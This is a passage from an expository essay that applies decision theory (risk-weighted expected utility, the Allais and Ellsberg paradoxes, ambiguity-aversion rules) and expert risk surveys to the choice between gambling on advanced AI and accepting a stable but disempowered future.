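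This depends on who counts as badly off. If a person who reaches 70 has already had a full life, the young are worse off because they risk missing out on one, and the best launch date moves later. Bostrom rejects that view because superintelligence could restore the health that makes extra years worth having. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

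### Why the models disagree

How much caution a value of γ implies depends on what the curve applies to. Jones's planner with γ = 2 accepts a 29 percent chance of extinction in exchange for faster growth and longer lives. If the same curve applied to life-years, as Bostrom's does, immediate death would have a utility of minus infinity and the planner would accept no risk. Bostrom's 0.26 and Jones's 2 therefore can't be compared directly as measures of caution.

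Growiec and Prettner raise another difficulty, which is that γ in their model also governs how willing people are to let consumption vary over time. Economists can study that willingness by watching how people save and borrow, but it may reveal little about what risk of extinction those people would accept.

The position of death on the utility scale has an even larger effect. At γ = 2, Jones's planner accepts a risk of at most 7.1 percent, even for infinite wealth, while Growiec and Prettner's accepts only 0.001 percent for very fast growth. The models' discount and growth rates differ a little, but most of the gap comes from their different assumptions about how good life is today.

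Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption. Their published thresholds fit a starting level of consumption about 47,000 times higher, as if someone who consumes $47,000 a year could subsist on $1. Utility today is then so close to its ceiling that even unlimited wealth would barely raise it. At γ = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. Using Jones's figure of 6 years, with everything else in their main case unchanged, raises the acceptable risk from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent, because the planner is just as risk-averse but has more to gain.

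Jones's scale has the opposite problem. At γ = 2, his utility function reaches zero at a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Much of the world's population lives on less, and the function implies that these people would be better off dead, which hardly anyone would accept. Jones fits the function to the average American, and it becomes unreliable far from that level of consumption.

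A bleak stable order could lie well below that point. If people in it consumed a tenth of what Americans do now, it would rank below extinction on Jones's scale with γ = 2, but almost as high as life today on Growiec and Prettner's. But Growiec and Prettner also count permanent disempowerment as doom, which they give the same utility as extinction. Neither utility function measures how bad it would be to live without power, because consumption is the only part of a person's life that either one includes.

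The gamble on AI is also more attractive when the alternative is worse. Jones, like Growiec and Prettner, compares the gamble with a world that keeps getting richer and in which AI poses no danger. With γ = 2 and a yearly risk of 2 percent, Jones's planner refuses AI on behalf of people with average American consumption. For people with half as much, the planner would run AI for more than five years and accept about a 10 percent chance of extinction. For people with twice the average, the planner would refuse even at a yearly risk of 1 percent. A society facing the bleak order therefore can't apply these models' low thresholds to itself, because the models describe people with much more to lose.

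### Whose lives count

The status quo is fatal for Bostrom's patient but fairly safe for humanity, because new people are born as others die. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) show that the importance of this difference depends on how much people care about their descendants. A purely selfish person has no reason to care whether everyone else dies when they do. Someone who cares equally about all their descendants can treat children as partial insurance against their own death, but nothing insures a family against extinction. If the population is constant, individual deaths don't affect such a person's discount rate, and only the risk of extinction does.

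Bostrom's view counts everyone alive, so it isn't selfish, but it gives no weight to people who don't yet exist. Critics have objected that this leaves out much of what living people want. Many parents care more about their children's future than about living for centuries, and many people want humanity to continue after they die. One critic argued that the conclusion that humanity should gamble is built into the premises that only AI can save the present generation from death and that only the present generation matters.

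He replied that he doesn't think the person-affecting view is the whole truth, but that it is useful to work out the implications of one part of ethics at a time. The paper does consider love for children and grandchildren, but suggests that younger people's love for their parents and grandparents roughly cancels it out. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on current citizens than on the distant future. His critics answered that governments do plan for future people, for example when they store nuclear waste, and that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

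Even a small concern for future people changes the results a lot. One critic suggested supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. In the earlier example without discounting, where the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, that would extend the wait from 9.4 to almost 20 years and reduce the risk at launch from 19 percent to about 6 percent. The first few years of extra waiting harm living people very little, because a launch date near the one that is best for them is almost as good.

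Other critics questioned whether superintelligence is the only route to a much longer life. Ordinary medicine might slow ageing, or doctors might preserve people's brains until someone can revive them. He agreed that progress on either would make a longer wait for superintelligence better for existing people, but noted that anti-ageing research has been slow and that few people choose to be preserved.

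Another objection is that these models treat a chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of that share of the population. Bostrom notes that his risk figure could also stand for the expected share of the population that a launch kills. On that reading, under his simplest model, a launch is worthwhile even if it is certain to kill 97 percent of people and gives the other 3 percent 1,400 years each, because the average is 42 years instead of 40. Most people would surely reject this. Jones's planner also treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as no better or worse than a one-in-ten chance of extinction. Jones observes that many people think the two are different, and that this could justify accepting less risk.

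Finally, none of these models includes an outcome worse than death. Critics of Bostrom's paper pointed out that a technology able to keep people healthy for centuries could also keep them in servitude or misery for centuries. Suppose that misery would last 1,400 years and that each year of it would be half as bad as a good year is good. With the running example's probabilities, a 20 percent chance of flourishing adds 280 good years and a 10 percent chance of misery subtracts 70. The total of 210 still beats the 40 years that people would have without AI. The gamble would lose if the chance of misery rose above about 34 percent and the chance of extinction fell by the same amount. A planner who gave misery extra weight because it is the worst outcome would refuse the gamble at a lower chance of misery.

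## Giving extra weight to worse outcomes

A society can trust its welfare scores and still care more about how badly things might go than about how well. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a decision rule, risk-weighted expected utility (REU), that represents this attitude separately from diminishing returns. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, she gives the example of Bob, who would enjoy a second $50 as much as the first but would still prefer a sure $50 to a coin flip for $0 or $100. A concave utility function would misdescribe Bob, as it would Stefánsson's person who detests gambling, because Bob's reason concerns the gamble as a whole.

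### How the rule works

Buchak illustrates the rule with a trip to the beach. The weather has a 20 percent chance of being cold, which would give the trip a utility of 2. It has a 40 percent chance of being warm (utility 3) and a 40 percent chance of being hot (utility 6). The expected utility is

0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.

We can get the same answer by starting from the worst result and adding the improvements one at a time. The trip is certain to bring at least 2. It has a 0.8 chance of bringing at least 1 more, and a 0.4 chance of bringing another 3 on top of that:

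2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.

REU changes only the probabilities in this second sum. It replaces each probability p of doing at least so well with r(p), where the risk function r expresses the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p², the 0.8 becomes 0.64 and the 0.4 becomes 0.16, so the trip is worth

2 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 3 = 3.12.

For the general formula, list the possible utilities from the worst, u₁, to the best, uₙ, and let Pⱼ be the probability of getting at least uⱼ. Then

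REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

The risk function must give 0 for a probability of 0 and 1 for a probability of 1, and it must rise in between. A convex function, which gets steeper as p rises, represents caution, while a concave one, such as the square root of p, represents a taste for risk. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew notes in *Buchak on risk and rationality* that expected utility theory is the special case in which r(p) = p, so Buchak's rule permits everything that expected utility theory permits and much more.

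### The running example with a risk function

The next table applies r(p) = p² to the contest. It uses the welfare scores themselves as utilities, so any caution comes from the risk function alone.

| Level | Points added | Probability of reaching it | Probability squared | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least lasting misery | −50 (starting point) | 1 | 1 | −50 |
| At least extinction | 50 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 40.5 |
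| Flourishing | 100 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 4 |

The contest is worth −50 + 40.5 + 4 = −5.5. The stable order has only one possible result, so it is worth 10 under any risk function, and this society chooses it. The contest also ranks below certain extinction, and Pettigrew bases an argument about human survival on rankings of this kind.

Squaring the probabilities lowers the contest's value by 20.5 points, from 15 to −5.5. The weight on flourishing falls from 0.2 to 0.04, which accounts for 16 of those points. The weight on lasting misery rises from 0.1 to 0.19, which accounts for the other 4.5. Misery gains weight because it is the contest's worst ending, not because it is terrible. In a gamble among three wonderful futures with the same probabilities, the least wonderful would gain just as much weight.

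A society can be much less cautious than this and still refuse the contest:

| Risk function | Value of the contest | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of p | 42.2 | Contest |
| p | 15 | Contest |
| p to the power 1.15 | 10.0 | Almost exactly level |
| p to the power 1.5 | 1.6 | Stable order |
| p² | −5.5 | Stable order |
| p³ | −12.8 | Stable order |

Caution of this kind differs from a curved utility function when the stakes grow. With the CARA curve used earlier, no improvement in flourishing could make the contest worth choosing. With r(p) = p², the contest is worth choosing once flourishing scores more than 487.5. The same society would turn down an even chance of losing 10 points or gaining 12, as the society with the curve did. But it would accept an even chance of losing 35 points or gaining anything over 105, which the other society would refuse however large the gain. For any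 even chance, it requires the possible gain to be more than three times the possible loss. That seems excessive for trivial bets, especially for someone who expects to face many of them, but it doesn't lead to the absurd refusals that Rabin derived from concave utility.

### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that no utility function can explain, concave or otherwise. The prizes below depend on which of 100 numbered tickets is drawn.

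| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, riskier | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| First choice, safer | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Second choice, riskier | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, safer | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Most people take the riskier option in the first choice and the safer one in the second. Buchak describes how such a person might reason. In the first choice, the worst result is $0 either way, and a 10 percent chance of winning is hardly worse than an 11 percent chance, so they go for the bigger prize. In the second choice, the safer option guarantees $1 million, and the chance of $5 million isn't enough to make up for losing that guarantee.

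Under expected utility theory, preferring the riskier option in the first choice means that

0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0) > 0.11 u($1m),

after subtracting what the two options share. Preferring the safer option in the second choice means that

0.11 u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0).

These contradict each other whatever the three utilities are.

REU allows both preferences. Suppose that $0 has a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2, and that r(p) = p². In the first choice, the riskier option is worth 0.02 and the safer one 0.0121. In the second, the riskier option is worth 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901 and the safer one 1. Raising the chance of winning from 10 to 11 percent adds only 0.0021 to r(p), whereas raising it from 99 to 100 percent adds 0.0199. REU doesn't always produce this pattern, though. If $5 million had five times the utility of $1 million, a person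 with this risk function would take the riskier option both times.

### The sure-thing principle

The two Allais choices differ only in the prize on tickets 12–100, and within each choice that prize is the same for both options. The statistician Leonard Savage built his version of expected utility theory on the sure-thing principle, which makes such shared results irrelevant. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), if two options have the same results whenever some event E does not happen, a person's preference between them should depend only on what happens if E does happen. This principle is the counterpart of von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition for cases where people supply their own probabilities.

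A cautious society can violate the principle when it chooses between AI futures. Suppose there is an even chance that a foreign power has already settled humanity's fate. If it hasn't, the society can choose either the stable order or a gamble with a 40 percent chance of flourishing and a 60 percent chance of extinction. With r(p) = p², the best choice depends on what the foreign power would have done:

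| Result if the foreign power has settled it | Value of choosing the stable order | Value of choosing the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 2.5 | 4 |
| The stable order | 10 | 8.5 |

The society can't influence the foreign power, and its decision has an effect only if that power has done nothing. A risk-neutral society would therefore gamble in both cases. The cautious society gambles only in the first, where humanity might die out whatever the society chooses. In the second, choosing the stable order guarantees survival, which the cautious society doesn't want to give up.

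### Buchak's case for weighting by rank

Buchak defends this as a rational way for people to pursue their ends. Decision theory, as she understands it, formalises reasoning about means and ends. A utility function represents how much someone values each end, and probabilities represent how likely each action is to achieve it. But these two judgements don't determine whether a person should prefer an action that guarantees something fairly good to one that might lead to something much better. The person must also decide how much risk of a worse result to accept for the chance of a better one. Two people could agree completely about values and probabilities and still reasonably adopt different strategies.

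Expected utility theory requires judging a gamble by its average utility. One traditional argument for this is that good and bad luck tend to cancel out over many similar gambles, so going by the average works well in the long run. That argument is weak for a society that chooses its AI future only once.

Buchak's rule still forbids choosing an option that would turn out worse than another however events unfolded. Because r rises with p, improving an outcome never makes an option less attractive, whereas it can under the rule of choosing the lowest variance. Buchak also proved that if someone's preferences meet certain conditions weaker than those of expected utility theory, those preferences determine a single probability function, a single risk function and a utility function that is fixed except for its zero and unit.

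This helps with the earlier puzzle, in which two people disagree about the stable order's score and about caution but make the same choices under expected utility theory. If the cautious person has a convex risk function, the two will choose differently in some problems like Allais's. To tell which view a society held, we would need to see how it chose in such problems, or at least how it answered hypothetical questions about them.

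### Should the sure-thing principle hold?

Savage reported the usual preferences when he considered Allais's example, but then realised, as the economist Peter Hammond recounts, that they violated his own theory. Savage wrote that preferences, being subjective, can't be mistaken in one important sense, but that "in a different, more subtle sense they can be". His reaction matters because the popularity of the Allais pattern shows only that people choose this way, and they might change their minds after seeing the table of tickets.

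Someone who cares about guarantees can study the table and keep the same preferences. The prize on tickets 12–100 is the same for both options, but it matters to them because it determines whether the safer option guarantees a fortune. This reply works only for people who already accept that a gamble's overall shape can matter, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who shares Savage's view.

A more practical argument concerns information. In the case where the foreign power would impose the stable order, suppose the society could find out, before choosing, whether the power had done so. If it learned that the decision was still open, it would compare a sure 10 with a 40 percent chance of flourishing, which it would value at 0.16 × 100 = 16, so it would gamble. Viewed in advance, however, finding out and then gambling if the decision is open is worth only 8.5, while choosing the stable order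 without finding out is worth 10. The society would therefore give up as much as 1.5 points to avoid finding out.

The philosopher Briggs objects that people who refuse the information miss an option that is better by their own standards, because they could accept it, along with any bonus for doing so, and still choose the safe option. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak replies that this depends on whether they can commit themselves to a plan. Those who can should plan to choose the safe option and stick to that plan after they learn the answer. Those who can't are like two players in a game who each make their best move and get a result neither wanted. The result is unfortunate, but neither player has been irrational. Buchak accepts that anyone who treats their later choices as beyond their control, and also thinks it irrational to end up with the worse plan, has to reject REU.

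Societies often resemble the two players, because one government can't easily bind the next. A cautious government might then block research into whether a gamble on AI was still open, for fear of what its successor would do with the answer. That would be a real loss even if nobody had reasoned badly. Buchak also acknowledges Briggs's point that REU makes it harder to break a decision into parts. The cautious society had to know what the foreign power would do, which a risk-neutral society could have ignored.

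### Moving caution into the outcomes

Some defenders of expected utility theory say that the usual description of the Allais choices leaves out regret, which makes winning nothing after turning down a certain $1 million worse than winning nothing on a long shot. If the two results are different outcomes, they can have different utilities, and the choices no longer contradict the theory.

If the three prizes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, the riskier option in the second choice has an expected utility of 1.09, against 1 for the safer one. Regret has only a 1 percent chance of occurring, so to justify choosing the safer option it would have to be more than nine times as bad as winning $1 million is good. Much weaker regret would be enough if $5 million were worth only slightly more than $1 million. Regret explains caution about extinction even less well, since nobody would be left to feel it.

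Pettigrew's version, in *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), doesn't rely on feelings. He attaches utility to an outcome together with the act that led to it, so that £50 from a safe choice and £50 from a gamble can have different utilities. To find the new utility, he multiplies the old one by the outcome's weight under REU divided by its probability. In the contest, flourishing has a weight of 0.04 and a probability of 0.2, so its factor is 0.2 and its utility falls from 100 to 20. The factor for misery is 1.9, which lowers its utility from −50 to −95. Extinction stays at 0. The ordinary expected utility of the contest is then

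0.2 × 20 + 0.7 × 0 + 0.1 × (−95) = −5.5,

exactly as under REU. Pettigrew's method always gives the same choices as Buchak's, so he isn't arguing that a cautious society should take the contest. He disagrees with her about what its caution consists of.

He wants to keep the average because he thinks an option's value should estimate how good its result will be, and he showed that a set of estimates that departs from expected utility is always less accurate overall than some set that follows it. Buchak illustrates this with two bets on a fair coin, one paying 100 for heads and the other 100 for tails. Someone who maximises expected utility values each bet at 50, while someone with r(p) = p² values each at 25. Whichever way the coin lands, the squared errors add up to 5,000 for the first person and 6,250 for the second. Buchak answers that an option's value measures how well it serves someone's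 aims and is not a forecast, and that a cautious person considers it more important to be right about bad results than about good ones.

Her main objection to Pettigrew's new utilities is that their order can depend on an arbitrary choice of zero. The running example shows the problem clearly. Adding 50 to every welfare score changes nothing of substance, because the zero is only a convention. But the new utilities change places:

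| Ending of the contest | Factor | New utility | New utility after adding 50 to every score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 0.2 | 20 | 30 |
| Extinction | 1.1 | 0 | 55 |
| Lasting misery | 1.9 | −95 | 0 |

In the last column, extinction resulting from the contest ranks above flourishing resulting from it. Both columns represent the same preferences between options, so it is hard to see how either could show what the society thinks of the endings themselves.

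Buchak also objects that utility should measure ends, and that Pettigrew's method mixes ends with means. Pettigrew replies that people reasonably care how results come about. He follows the philosopher Bernard Williams in pointing out that someone may consider a death worse if they caused it themselves. This is plausible for killing, and perhaps for recklessly gambling with humanity's future. It is less plausible that a flourishing world would be worth only a fifth as much to the people living in it because their ancestors had been lucky.

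A looser approach would let the utility of an outcome vary freely with the act. Schwarz accepts that any behaviour can then fit expected utility theory, because utility covers everything a person ultimately cares about. Buchak worries that we could then infer nothing about someone's next choice from their choice between two gambles. Pettigrew avoids this problem by fixing the factors with a formula, but the formula contains Buchak's risk function.

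### Caution on other people's behalf

Even if people may be cautious about their own lives, the same caution might be wrong when they are trying to help others. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, argues that choices about other people's welfare should maximise its expected value. Suppose that each $100 given to one of two charities does 2 units of good, each $100 given to the other does 1, and a donor with $200 has no idea which is which. The expected good is 3 units however the donor divides the money. A cautious donor with r(p) = p² would still prefer to split it evenly, because that guarantees 3 units, while giving everything to one charity is worth only 2.5 to them. Snowden denies that this caution is a good reason for altruists to split their donations.

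Snowden allowed for one exception in *Does risk aversion give an agent with purely altruistic preferences* (2015). Donors who might become discouraged after a failure could reasonably choose safer options in the short term so that they keep giving. This helps maintain the donor's motivation, but it doesn't make uncertain welfare less valuable.

The case for neutrality is easier to see if we consider the people who benefit. Under REU, as with the curved welfare score, a cure that does patients the same good in any world would count for more in some worlds than in others. With r(p) = p², a society would count a one-point cure at a fifth of its expected value if it were available only when the contest ended in flourishing, and at 1.9 times its expected value if it were available only when the contest ended in misery. People in the miserable world may have a stronger claim to help because they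 are worse off, but the welfare scores can account for that directly. REU would give extra weight to the worst ending even if everyone in it were thriving.

Buchak's account suggests the reply that altruism gives a person the goal of doing as much good as possible, but doesn't determine whether they should secure a decent result or try for an excellent one. She thinks there may even be a good case that choices affecting others require caution. Many people would expect a trustee to be more careful with a child's savings than with their own. This is weak evidence, though, because money has diminishing returns, so a trustee who cared only about the child's expected welfare would also avoid large risks.

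The choice between the two AI futures is only partly altruistic, because the people making it would live with the result, as would later generations who had no say. If Snowden is right, caution should count for less the more the decision concerns those generations, but it might still decide the matter. A society that gave three quarters of the weight to expected value and a quarter to the cautious valuation would value the contest at 0.75 × 15 + 0.25 × (−5.5), or about 9.9, and would narrowly choose the stable order.

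## When the probabilities are unknown

The calculations for the contest so far assume that society knows the probabilities. But a society that accepts the welfare scores and is neutral about risk might still hesitate, because nobody can tell whether the chance of flourishing is 10, 20 or 30 percent. Decision theorists call this kind of uncertainty "ambiguity" and reserve the word "risk" for gambles with known probabilities, such as a bet on a fair coin.

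### Ellsberg's urns

The economist Daniel Ellsberg made the distinction famous in 1961 with bets on coloured balls. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A player names a colour, draws a ball and wins $100 if it matches. Most people would rather draw from the first urn, whichever colour they bet on.

No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain this. Someone who prefers to bet on red from the first urn must think red has less than an even chance in the second. If they also prefer to bet on black from the first urn, they must think the same of black, but the two chances have to add up to 1. A curved utility function or a risk function can't explain these preferences either. Every bet here pays either $100 or nothing, so someone with either function would still prefer whichever bet they thought was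 more likely to win.

Another of Ellsberg's urns holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions:

| Bet | Winning balls out of 90 | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 60 | 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 30 to 90 | 1/3 to 1 |
| Black or yellow | 60 | 2/3 |

Most people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". Each time, they choose the bet whose chance of winning they know. But the second pair of bets is the first pair with a prize for yellow added to each, so these preferences violate Savage's sure-thing principle.

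### Choosing with a set of probabilities

A society that can't settle on one assignment of probabilities can use a set of them, containing every assignment it takes seriously. Call the set C, and write E_p[u] for an option's expected utility under assignment p. The most cautious rule, maxmin expected utility, values an option at its lowest expected utility:

V = min E_p[u], over all p in C.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out the theory behind this rule in 1989. If C includes every possible mix of balls in the second urn, a bet on that urn is worth nothing under the rule, because the urn might hold no balls of the chosen colour.

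Alpha-maximin is less extreme. It also gives some weight to the best case:

V = α × max E_p[u] + (1 − α) × min E_p[u].

Here α lies between 0 and 1. A value of 0 gives maxmin, and any value below one half expresses ambiguity aversion. (Some economists use α for the weight on the worst case instead.)

Suppose that society thinks the contest's probabilities could lie anywhere between a pessimistic assignment and an optimistic one:

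| Assignment | Flourishing | Extinction | Lasting misery | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 2.5 |
| Middle | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 15 |
| Optimistic | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 27.5 |

With the welfare scores as utilities and α = 1/4, the contest is worth

0.25 × 27.5 + 0.75 × 2.5 = 8.75.

The stable order is free of ambiguity in this example and is worth 10, so this society chooses it. The two options have equal value when α is 0.3. A society with α = 1/2 would value the contest at 15 and gamble.

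The society with α = 1/4 rejects the contest because its average might be as low as 2.5, not because the endings are far apart. If it learned that the middle assignment was exactly right, it would value the contest at 15 and choose it, even though the endings would be just as far apart.

Maxmin and alpha-maximin use only the extremes of the set, regardless of how plausible they are. In 2005 Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published an alternative, the smooth model, which uses every assignment. Society weights each assignment by its plausibility, applies a concave function to the option's expected utility under each one, and takes the weighted average of the results. Because the function is concave, assignments under which the option does badly count for more.

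Suppose that the pessimistic and optimistic assignments are equally plausible and the function is −exp(−x/10). The contest's certainty equivalent is 8.6, so the stable order ranks higher. Replacing the 10 with 20 makes the curve gentler and raises the certainty equivalent to 11.3, so the contest ranks higher. The ranking switches when this number is about 14. The arithmetic is like that of diminishing returns, except that the curve applies to the average under each assignment rather than to the endings.

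### Why the odds for AI are ambiguous

Regulators can estimate how likely a new drug is to harm the liver because doctors have recorded many cases of liver damage and know what it looks like. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with advanced AI, where many of the possible harms have never happened and some are things nobody has imagined. No AI has ruled the world, and rival AI systems have never fought for control of it, so nobody can use past cases to estimate how often either situation would end well.

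Carpenter and colleagues distinguish two difficulties. Sometimes people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them, which economists call Knightian uncertainty after Frank Knight. With AI, people may not even be able to list all the possible events. Maxmin, alpha-maximin and the smooth model address only the first difficulty. The running example avoids the second by using three very broad endings, but a future that nobody has imagined might not fit any of them.

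Experts' estimates of the probabilities vary widely. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The middle 90 percent of their answers ran from 0 to 70 percent, according to Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

Recent estimates by well-known researchers vary just as widely. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99.99 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, puts it at 10 to 20 percent, while Yann LeCun, another pioneer, considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton added that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

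Larger groups have produced these estimates in 2026:

- Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers catastrophes caused by AI that kill more than 10 percent of the world's people within five years. The median expert gave a 2 percent chance of one by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10 percent if it is rapid.
- In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. A catastrophe here could mean over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses.
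- Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent as of March, with AI contributing about 3 points, as Growiec and Prettner report.

These figures measure different things. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that many experts give no time frame, and that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or a broader catastrophe. The 2023 survey is especially hard to use here because its question combined extinction, which is one possible ending of the contest, with permanent disempowerment, which describes the stable order. Society also needs to know what would happen if it chose the contest, but respondents estimated what will happen.

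Disagreement among experts creates ambiguity for a society that has to act on their advice and doesn't know whom to trust, even if each expert is quite sure of a number. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey, found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. Learning more might bring their estimates closer together and so reduce some of the ambiguity, though they would still have no record of AI conflict or AI rule to go on.

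Agreement can be misleading too. Kauk put the 2023 survey's question to 241 language models, and the middle 90 percent of their answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. Their answers probably reflected their training data, including published polls of experts. A government that asked several AI systems for the odds could therefore wrongly conclude that people agree on them.

### Which assignments belong in the set?

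Critics object that the choice depends on which assignments society includes in the set, and the theory gives little guidance on that. If the running example's range were half as wide, the contest's expected value would run from 8.75 to 21.25. With α still at 1/4, the contest would be worth 11.9, and society would gamble. At that α, society would choose the contest whenever the range was centred on 15 and narrower than 20 points.

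Including everyone's probability estimates doesn't solve the problem. If they ranged from certain flourishing to certain misery, the contest would be worth 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × (−50) = −12.5, and evidence about the probabilities would change that value only if it was strong enough to rule out one of the extremes. Under maxmin, a single extreme pessimist could determine society's choice.

Defenders can reply that a single probability assignment is just as sensitive. In the running example, a risk-neutral society that moved from the pessimistic assignment towards the optimistic one would switch to the contest when the chance of flourishing passed 16 percent. Using a set at least lets researchers see this sensitivity and identify which disagreements could change the choice.

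The smooth model allows another reply, because society can give an extreme estimate a tiny weight instead of fully including or excluding it. But society needs exact weights for the probability assignments. If it knows too little to put a number on the chance of flourishing, it is hard to see how it could know those weights.

### Reversed plans and unwanted information

An ambiguity-averse person can also make a plan and then abandon it for no good reason. Suppose someone who follows maxmin and values money linearly can bet on a draw from the urn with 30 red balls, for a prize of $100. A bet on black or yellow is worth $67 to them and a bet on red or yellow is worth $33, so they choose black or yellow.

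Before paying out, the organiser looks at the ball, says whether it is yellow and allows the player to switch bets. Both bets win if it is yellow, but otherwise the player has to compare red with black. The urn could hold from 0 to 60 black balls, so the chance of red is now between 1/3 and 1. The chance of black is only between 0 and 2/3, so the player switches to red.

Yet the two bets differed only when the ball wasn't yellow, and the player had planned to back black in that case. Someone who foresees the switch would expect the information to replace a plan worth $67 with one worth $33, and would pay up to $33 not to hear it. With α = 1/4, they would still pay up to $17.

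Buchak's reply in defense of REU, that people can make a plan and keep to it, can also be used here. It has the same weakness for governments, which can't easily bind their successors.

Another solution, which the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider developed in 2003, is to allow only sets of probabilities under which these reversals can't happen. In the urn, this means combining every possible chance of yellow with every possible chance of red among the other balls. The player then values a bet on black or yellow at nothing and a bet on red or yellow at $33, so they choose red or yellow from the start and never switch. But their plans become consistent only because they disregard the known fact that exactly a third of the balls are red. The enlarged set includes assignments in which the chance of red is as low as 1/9 or as high as 1.

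### Is a best estimate always available?

Some critics deny that society needs a set of probability assignments. Nothing about Ellsberg's second urn favours either colour, so an even chance seems a reasonable estimate. A society could likewise adopt the middle assignment for the contest, value the contest at 15 and gamble.

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa strengthened this case by pointing out that a player facing the second urn can toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on. Their chance of winning is then one half whatever the urn contains, so they have no reason to pay extra for the first urn.

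The coin works because the player can bet on either colour. A society can't win the contest by betting on extinction. It could toss a coin to choose between the contest and the stable order, but if the contest came up, the chance of flourishing would still be unknown. Flourishing, extinction and misery also aren't interchangeable in the way that red and black balls are, so a society can't use symmetry to reach a best estimate of their probabilities.

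Averaging the experts' estimates gives a number that depends on the kind of average used. In the 2023 survey, the median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, dismisses every such figure as "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that combining baseless numbers produces another baseless number. If that is right, it also weakens the case for ambiguity aversion, because the lowest and highest probabilities in society's set would be baseless too.

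Even a poor estimate might be a better guide than a deliberately gloomy one. With α = 1/4, society values the contest as a risk-neutral society would if the chances of flourishing and misery were 15 percent and 12.5 percent. Critics can ask why society should act as if it believed those figures when it has no more reason to believe them than the middle assignment. Defenders answer that the rule doesn't represent a belief. People who avoid betting on either colour from the second urn want to limit how badly they would do if their best guess was wrong, and they don't think that both colours are unlikely.

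That reason is easier to accept from people who are choosing for themselves. *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion* (2020) argues that if a planner knows a citizen would accept an ambiguous option, and has no better information, the planner can't justify imposing caution that lowers the citizen's expected well-being. But citizens probably differ in their attitudes to the contest, and they must all share one AI future.

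### From climate policy to AI

Economists have applied these rules more fully to climate change than to AI. They distinguish risk within a model, ambiguity about which model is right, and misspecification, the possibility that all the models are wrong. In 2013 Antony Millner, Simon Dietz and Geoffrey Heal applied the smooth model to competing scientific estimates of how much the planet warms in response to carbon dioxide. Ambiguity aversion made cutting emissions more valuable, in some plausible cases much more so, because cutting emissions helps most if the worst estimates are right.

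The same method is harder to apply to AI. Carpenter and colleagues note that climate scientists can measure temperatures and sea levels and have established models for projecting them. Nobody has comparable models of how rival AI systems would fight or how an AI ruler would treat people.

Mudekereza (2025), in *Robust Social Planning*, asks what a planner should do when people disagree and all their beliefs may be distorted. The paper opens with disagreement about AI, but its applications are to medical treatment, asset prices and macroeconomics. The planner wants to add up people's welfare and to follow their unanimous preferences when they share the same tastes. Mudekereza proves that a planner who also guards against misspecification always adopts one person's belief and ignores the rest, rather than blending them. Such a planner regards a blend of two models as a statistical artefact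 with less support than either model alone.

If half of a society held the pessimistic assignment and half the optimistic one, averaging the two would give the contest a value of 15. A planner who adopted a single person's belief would either value the contest at 2.5 and choose the stable order, or value it at 27.5 and choose the contest. Worrying about misspecification therefore doesn't always lead to the safer option.

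Mudekereza shows that blending becomes possible again under a different unanimity condition, if people have different tastes and some of them share at least one belief. The planner then gives more weight to more confident people, meaning those who consider a narrower range of probabilities. This could work badly for decisions about AI, because someone certain of doom or of safety would count for more than Hinton, who admits to guessing, and nobody has a record of correct predictions about AI takeover to justify such confidence.

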